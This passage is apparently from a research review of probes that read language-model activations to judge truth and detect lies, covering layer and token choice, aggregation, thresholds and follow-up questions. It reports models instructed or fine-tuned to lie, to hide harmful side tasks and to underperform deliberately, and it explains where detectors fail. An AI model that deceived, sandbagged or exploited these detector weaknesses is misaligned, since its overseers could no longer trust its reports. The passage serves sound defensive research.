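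Most other models showed the same opposition wherever there was a clear truth direction. The main exception was the larger of two mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward output supported the truth direction. In these models, a router sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, so true and false versions of a sentence may pass through different networks. That would make the comparison unreliable, but Vicidomini did not check whether this happened.

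Switching components off gave similar results. Zeroing the feed-forward outputs in the three layers after the best one raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models tested. Zeroing attention instead lowered it in eight of them, sometimes only slightly.

However, saying that the feed-forward blocks "oppose" the truth signal overstates what they do. Removing the part of their output along the truth direction raised AUROC by only 0.014 on average, which leaves most of the decline unexplained. In three of six models, removing the rest of their output lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03, so later layers evidently use some of it. The blocks may simply be replacing a completed judgement of truth with information for predicting the next word.

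Feed-forward blocks can retrieve a fact at the subject and later weaken the truth signal at a different token, the full stop, so the weakening does not conflict with the research on recall. All the evidence for weakening comes from one dataset and from small models that could complete fewer than half of its facts.

### Three accounts of how a model judges truth

The toy network produces its truth signal by comparing the stated attribute with the recalled one. A large model might do the same, track how coherent the text is, or compute a general truth signal that applies to any kind of claim, and these three possibilities lead to different predictions.

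| Account | Tokens | Layers | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | From the stated attribute onwards | Once the model has enriched the subject | Labels reversed |
| Fit with the text | Every token, including those before the claim is complete | Early for words that often occur together, later for anything that needs a full prediction | Often reversed, depending on what people usually write |
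| General judgement | The end of the claim, or wherever the model needs a verdict | After any recall, calculation or negation | Labels correct |

The accounts are compatible, because a model could use matching in some layers and build a general judgement from it in others. Two of them apply even to the toy network, which computes a match and is rewarded for doing so because the truth of one claim is correlated with the truth of the next.

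Matching explains well why the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues labeled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. But matching needs a stored attribute, so it explains little about sums or counts, which become readable at later layers.

If models track fit, a truth probe should respond to the surrounding text even when the statement stays the same. Schouten and colleagues saw this when premises made of random characters shifted their probes' outputs. Tracking fit would also lead a model to confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests for this confusion by showing models obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, followed by surprising truths and common misconceptions. During training, models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true. The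 toy network can't show this difference, because its "true" attribute is simply the one that most often follows a subject. But fit can't be the whole explanation, because truth probes trained on factual statements also work where truth and probability diverge.

If a model judges truth in general, a single direction should work for unrelated kinds of claim. In *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a direction fitted to true and false arithmetic also separated questions whose correct answer was "true" from those whose answer was "false", with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85. The AUROC fell to chance (0.44 to 0.51) when the statements in a question depended on each other's truth in a circle. So the direction also works for claims outside arithmetic, but perhaps only when the model can settle the answer step by step.

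Other results suggest that a general direction captures only part of what a model represents about truth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that a single direction had an AUROC of 0.79 on CounterFact, compared with 0.85 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single direction fell to 0.64, while the full probe scored 0.84. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made models more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made them slightly worse. Models may therefore not rely on the general direction for their answers, even though a probe can read it.

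Vicidomini has proposed testing pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", which differ only in the operator. Small models can probably do this arithmetic, but they have to compute the answer instead of recalling a fact about a subject. He predicts that the truth direction for these pairs will partly align with those for stored facts. If it is orthogonal to them, the directions found for cities and languages are probably specific to recalled facts.

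## Which layer and which tokens a lie detector should read

Anyone building a lie detector has to choose a layer and a set of tokens before knowing what the lies will look like. Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model makes it while believing the opposite, so a detector should flag those statements but not honest mistakes. Some recent detectors average a probe's scores over a whole response at one layer, while others ask the model a follow-up question and read its answer.

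### One layer and every token of the response

Many later detectors start from the design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. The researchers give the model a simple factual statement twice, as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict which instruction came before from the activations at the statement's tokens. It skips the last five tokens, so it reads only an incomplete claim, such as "The blue whale is the".

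Both copies contain the same words, so the probe learns to recognize activations that occur when a model is told to deceive, rather than to separate true statements from false ones. It will catch uninstructed lies only if they produce similar activations.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reads layer 22 of 80, a relative depth of 0.275. The blog post *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, which repeats the experiment on a smaller model, reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose this layer from a sweep on role-playing data. They also tested the probe on role-playing data, so its score there may be slightly too high. The choice of layer mattered little on most of the other tests, but on one about insider trading, scores dropped sharply beyond layer 29. At layer 22, AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on all four test sets.

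To judge a response, the detector scores each of its tokens and takes the average.

### Mean, maximum and last-token scores

Natarajan and colleagues list aggregation errors among this probe's known failures. In these errors, the individual token scores are sensible, but averaging them produces the wrong verdict.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, including a four-token false phrase. The probe correctly gives those four tokens a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The average is (96 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9) / 100, or about 0.13. An honest short story might score 0.2 throughout, because the probe also responds slightly to fiction. Averaging would then rank the story as more deceptive than the lie. The table compares the two with an honest answer in which one token happens to score 0.95.

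| Response of 100 tokens | Mean | Maximum | Last token | Highest average of four neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest except for one false phrase | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Honest short story | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Honest, with one stray high score | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Taking the maximum score finds the false phrase but ranks the stray token even higher. This problem gets worse in longer answers. If each honest token independently has a 1% chance of an extreme score, the chance of at least one is 18% in a 20-token answer and 63% in a 100-token answer.

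In this example, reading only the last token misses the false phrase, which is a known risk in long replies. The four-token window gives the right order only because it happens to be as long as the false phrase. Reading the exact answer tokens would also avoid the dilution, but a lie detector usually has no reference answer to help find them.

Some detectors average the activation vectors first and score the result. For a linear probe this changes nothing, at least before the sigmoid, because

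w · (average of h) + b = average of (w · h + b)

The false phrase is therefore just as diluted.

### How token averages affect the threshold

A detector also needs a threshold above which it flags a response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of harmless responses, and reported that the detector caught 96% of the lies in the role-playing data. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses, although the detector judges each response by its average token score. When they set the threshold on the averages, the detector caught 73.2% of the lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that another reproduction of the probe, at the same layer, caught 86.7% of lies, with an AUROC of 0.963.

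Differences in response length could explain why a threshold based on single tokens flags too many harmless responses, even though averages vary less than single tokens and should need a lower threshold. Suppose 95 harmless responses have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and another five have five high-scoring tokens each. The short responses contribute 25 of 19,025 tokens, or 0.13%, so they barely affect the 99th percentile of tokens. But they are 5% of the responses, so a threshold set at that percentile would flag five times as many harmless responses as intended. Correcting this means raising the threshold, which makes the detector miss more lies.

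This correction changes the share of lies caught by more than 20 percentage points, even though the probe, the layer and the ranking of responses stay the same. That change is larger than many of the differences researchers report between layers.

### Two thousand probes

To measure how much each design choice matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the layer (20, 25 or 31) and the tokens. The token options were the first five tokens of the response, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or only the chat's fixed formatting tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC was associated with each choice, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

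| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These figures suggest that the wording of the instructions matters far more than where the probe reads, but a variance share depends on which options the researchers compared. Suppose that two instructions give average AUROCs of 0.6 and 0.8, and two layers give 0.68 and 0.72. If the effects add up, the variance is 0.01 from the instructions and 0.0004 from the layers, so the layers account for about 4%. If the researchers had instead compared a very early layer that averages 0.6 with a later one that averages 0.8, the layers would account for 50%, even though the effect of the instructions would be the same.

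The three layers tested in Gemma are all between about half and three quarters of the way up its 42 layers. The study therefore shows that the choice among reasonable layers mattered little, and the share for layers would probably have been much larger if layer 2 had been included. The token options also left out the maximum and the last token. The instructions, by contrast, were varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs, including seven controls about things like joking or misunderstanding, and any control pair in the comparison would raise the share for instructions.

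The 2,000 probes were scored on 150 responses from three datasets, and at least two of those datasets mostly contain lies the model was asked to tell. The choice of layer might matter more for detecting subtler lies.

The choice of training instructions makes a large difference, but instructions that improve a probe's accuracy on one model can reduce it on a closely related one. Cooney and colleagues trained what they call the Apollo-style probe, designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on the more varied instructions from this study. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen3.5-27B. The median across all their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

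### The same probes at two depths

Comparing layers that are further apart gives a different impression. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several types of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at relative depths of 0.2 and 0.66, expecting the deeper layer to do better. They tested the probes on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. The table gives AUROC at the shallower and the deeper layer. The response probe is a logistic regression applied to activations averaged over the response. The other two columns concern the answer to a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", where the researchers wrote "No" on the model's behalf.

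| What the model lies about | Response average | Follow-up answer | Follow-up answer, probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about itself, such as being an AI | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.43 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do hazardous tasks | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.42 → 0.12 | 0.94 → 0.95 |

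The deeper layer was better for detecting lies about the model itself but much worse for wrong answers to hazardous questions, where the probe went from weakly useful to reversed. A builder who picked the deeper layer because it did better on lies about the model would have a detector that works backwards on the hazardous questions. Probes on plain statements in Llama 3.1 had the opposite pattern, reversing the labels on negated statements in early layers and getting them right in later ones.

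Depth made no difference on the last dataset, because the response probe was almost completely reversed at both layers. Wrong labels may also explain some of the results for hazardous questions. Cooney and colleagues automatically checked Llama 3.3 70B's answers in the same test and disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers.

A probe's false alarm rate also depends on which layer it reads. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies a probe for deceptive intent to versions of Gemma 3 4B, including one trained to be selectively hostile. The probe flagged the hostile model 0% of the time in layers 11 to 16, 100% in layers 17 to 24 and 78% in layers 25 to 33. It flagged the ordinary model, without that training, 0%, 38% and 100% of the time in the same ranges, so in the late layers it flagged the ordinary model more often than the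 hostile one. The middle layers were clearly the best choice, but measuring only how often the probe caught the hostile model would not have revealed their high false alarm rate.

### A question after the response

Asking the model a follow-up question gives every response the same ending, so the detector doesn't have to find the lie within the response. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used this idea to build a probe called Did-You-Lie. After a response, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and tell it to answer only yes or no. The probe reads one layer of the residual stream at the answer token. If a reasoning model generates reasoning before its answer, the probe ignores those tokens.

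The training data are answers about which country a famous city is in. The model is told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed. "Yes" therefore always follows a lie, so the probe could classify those cases by detecting the word itself. "No" follows both honest answers and denied lies, so the probe needs some other difference to tell them apart.

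The layer, the type of classifier and its settings were chosen on 3,000 validation examples. The test used about 5,000 examples with different questions and instructions, so the layer was not chosen on the test data. However, both sets consist of trivia answers from models instructed to lie or be honest.

The researchers tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Lies were generally easier to detect in more capable models, but there were large exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.93 for GLM-4.7 and only 0.73 for the more capable Kimi K2.6. The wording of the question made little difference overall, with medians of 0.82 for "did you lie?" and 0.79 for two versions about honesty and truthfulness. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 depending on the wording.

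They then trained 13 models to lie, starting from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. One type of model, for example, believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The models state such beliefs in their written reasoning, which is the researchers' main evidence that the denials are lies. The third detector uses only the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" after 50 unrelated questions. The detectors' median results were as follows:

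| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe, average over the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe's score probably dropped more than these medians suggest. The 0.81 is the median over all the models, but the probe had scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models that the researchers later trained.

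On the trained liars, the Did-You-Lie probe has a higher balanced accuracy than the Apollo-style probe but the same AUROC. The two therefore rank lies and honest answers about equally well, and the difference is mainly in the threshold. Both thresholds come from ordinary requests. If a detector still flags 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches about 5% of lies, and 0.65 means it catches about 31%. The Did-You-Lie probe's threshold may transfer better because a fixed question and a one-word answer make ordinary requests and interrogations look more alike.

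Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the subject of the lies or the training caused the drop. They told Qwen3.5-27B to keep the user's gender secret, without fine-tuning it to lie. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the Apollo-style probe had 0.50. So reading the follow-up answer helps with this type of lie, but fine-tuning the model to lie removes much of the benefit. On the fine-tuned liars, a second language model that read their written reasoning did best, at 0.82. This comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

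A probe that reads the follow-up position also needs suitable training data. In the experiments by Moustafa and colleagues, follow-up probes trained on general examples of deception had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.55. Probes at the same token and layers scored 0.75 to 1.00 when the researchers trained them on half of each test dataset and tested them on the other half. Part of that gain may come from peculiarities of each dataset unrelated to lying. Even so, the activations at that token contained plenty of usable information that the probes trained on general examples missed.

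### Combining layers and tokens

If the best layer varies, a detector could read several and combine their scores. The simplest method trains one probe per layer and averages the outputs. How much this helps depends on whether the layers make different mistakes. If every layer's score has noise of size σ, and the noise in any two layers has a correlation of r, the noise in the average of n layers is

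σ · √((1 + (n − 1) · r) / n)

Suppose the mean scores for lies and honest answers are 1.5 standard deviations apart at each layer, and the scores are normally distributed. One layer then gives an AUROC of 0.86. Averaging six layers with independent noise would raise it to 0.995. But a later layer's residual stream contains most of what the earlier layers wrote, so errors at different layers are likely to be correlated. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8 between layers, averaging six layers raises the AUROC only to 0.88.

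Adding layers that do poorly on their own can make a probe worse. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* compares a probe on all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B with one on the five layers that had done best individually, all between layers 10 and 15. On role-playing data, which was not used to choose the five, the five-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.779 and the 32-layer probe 0.713. A probe on seven evenly spaced layers from 12 to 24 had 0.730. The five layers were chosen partly for how well each separated deceptive text from ordinary requests. The final comparison also included such requests, but the AUROC figures cover only honest and deceptive role-play.

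The same five-layer probe failed on insider trading, where the model has to report what information it used for a trade and may conceal a tip. Its AUROC was 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. It separated insider-trading text from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993, so it was mostly detecting the kind of scenario. The author suggests that concealing something and stating a falsehood leave different signals, and trained a new probe on the insider-trading responses to test this. That probe scored about 0.8 at every layer from 0 to 19, and doing this well at the lowest layer suggests that it relied more on word choice than on any judgement about deception.

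In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested combined layers on much larger models and with far more training data. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. They read six layers, evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and compared four probes:

- The linear ensemble trains a linear probe at each of the six layers and averages those whose training loss is below 0.6. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69, so this rule drops layers where the probe has learned almost nothing. It reads only the last token of the model's answer, apart from the end marker.
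- The neural ensemble does the same with small neural networks.
- The covariance probe joins the layers at each token, then uses the average over tokens and the way the features vary together.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

The last two read every token of the final exchange. None of them needs a search for the best layer, and the rule for dropping layers uses only the training data.

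All four usually read a follow-up answer that the researchers supply. After "Did you respond truthfully?", they run the model once with "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. For a model that has lied, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession. If something about the conversation, such as a fictional setting, adds the same amount c to both scores, it disappears:

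(score for "Yes" + c) − (score for "No" + c) = score for "Yes" − score for "No"

A probe that averages over a response has no comparable protection against the short story in the earlier example.

The main test was SHADE-Arena, where a model works as an agent on an ordinary task and sometimes also on a hidden, harmful one. The probes had to identify the steps after the hidden task began. On most of the larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. On Kimi K3, the two probes that read many tokens reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the neural ensemble and 0.89 for the linear one. The two ensembles read the same activations, so the neural ensemble closed more than half of the gap between 0.89 and 0.98 without reading more tokens. The rest may come from the additional tokens or from the more flexible probes, because the experiment changed both.

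The choice of question mattered mostly in small models. It changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 in the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. For longer tasks in a second test environment, the researchers used a more specific question about hidden side tasks because more general ones caused false alarms. So they chose that question with some knowledge of the test, although they had fixed the layers beforehand.

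Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the axial probe on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, and on an eighth model. Its median AUROC was 0.91, far above the earlier 0.75. It scored over 0.90 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at maths. The researchers suspect that the last model may not believe it has a hidden goal when they ask.

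This improvement is hard to attribute to the choice of layers and tokens. The new probes had a much larger and more varied training set, and the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning and denials that looked honest in that reasoning. A baseline that uses no activations, and instead compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie, had the same median AUROC of 0.91. On these models, the choice and wording of the question seem to account for much of the result.

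### The best layer when the style changes

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests how well a probe at a carefully chosen layer works when the data change. Four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters were told to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. A separate probe at each layer read the final token of the response. On data like the training data, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all four models.

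That best layer was 8 of 26 in the 1B model (relative depth 0.31), 33 of 34 in the 4B (0.97), 23 of 48 in the 12B (0.48) and 27 of 62 in the 27B (0.44). These depths are probably weak evidence of where Gemma represents deception, because when scores are this close to 1, a handful of responses can decide which layer comes first.

The near-perfect scores also raise doubts about what the probes detect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not be lies, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. If 29% of them were honest, a perfect lie detector would do no better than chance on those, and its overall AUROC would be about 0.86. A probe that reaches 0.998 must be detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model followed it.

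The researchers then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 in the 4B model and to 0.49 in the 27B model. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average to 0.98 in both models on the four styles left out of training. The final token evidently still contained enough information to separate the two groups, but nothing in the original training data penalized the probe for relying on style.

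A further experiment tested whether probes fail on a different kind of deception, such as role-play instead of false answers, because the layer was poorly chosen. The researchers first tested a probe at the layer that suited its training data, then moved it to the layer that suited the new data, and finally retrained it there on the old examples. Together, the changes lowered AUROC by 0.048 in the 12B model and by 0.028 in the 27B model. The choice of layer could not explain the remaining gaps of 0.34 and 0.43.

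### Validation data and training examples

The safest way to choose a layer is to train on one set of examples, compare layers on a second and report the result on a third. Skipping the third set often inflates the result only slightly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes models for information about the letters in words, measures this inflation with 12 layers per model. For each test set, it compares the test score of the layer that did best on the other data with the highest test score of any layer. Depending on the task, the highest score was 0.001 to 0.019 too high.

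The error grows with the number of options and shrinks with the number of examples. In Vicidomini's small dataset, the best layer beat chance even with shuffled labels. A builder who also compares token positions, scoring rules and follow-up questions is more likely to find a combination that does well by luck. In Natarajan and colleagues' search, the original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Choosing the instructions that did best on validation data raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing its results raised it to 0.797. Luck doesn't explain all of that last gain, because the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. But choosing instructions this way requires labelled examples of the lies in question.

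Validation data similar to the training data help avoid choosing a layer that did well by chance, but not one that fails on different lies. Cooney and colleagues kept their validation and test sets apart, and their detectors still did badly on models trained to lie. In Gemma 3, all the best layers looked perfect until the style changed. It would make more sense to compare layers on data that differ from the training set, such as new styles or types of lie, and to keep other styles and types for the final test. The comparison should include honest responses in the same difficult situations, since several of these probes responded to the scenario rather than the lie.

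Reading from a better position cannot make up for training examples that lack the relevant kind of deception. The original probe averaged 0.689 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes at that layer on 80% of each test dataset, and these reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that improvement will be due to shortcuts within each dataset, but the choice of layer was clearly not what limited the original probe.

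In an experiment reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. This almost entirely removes the need to choose a position to read, because a fine-tuned model can draw on all its layers and every earlier token. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.
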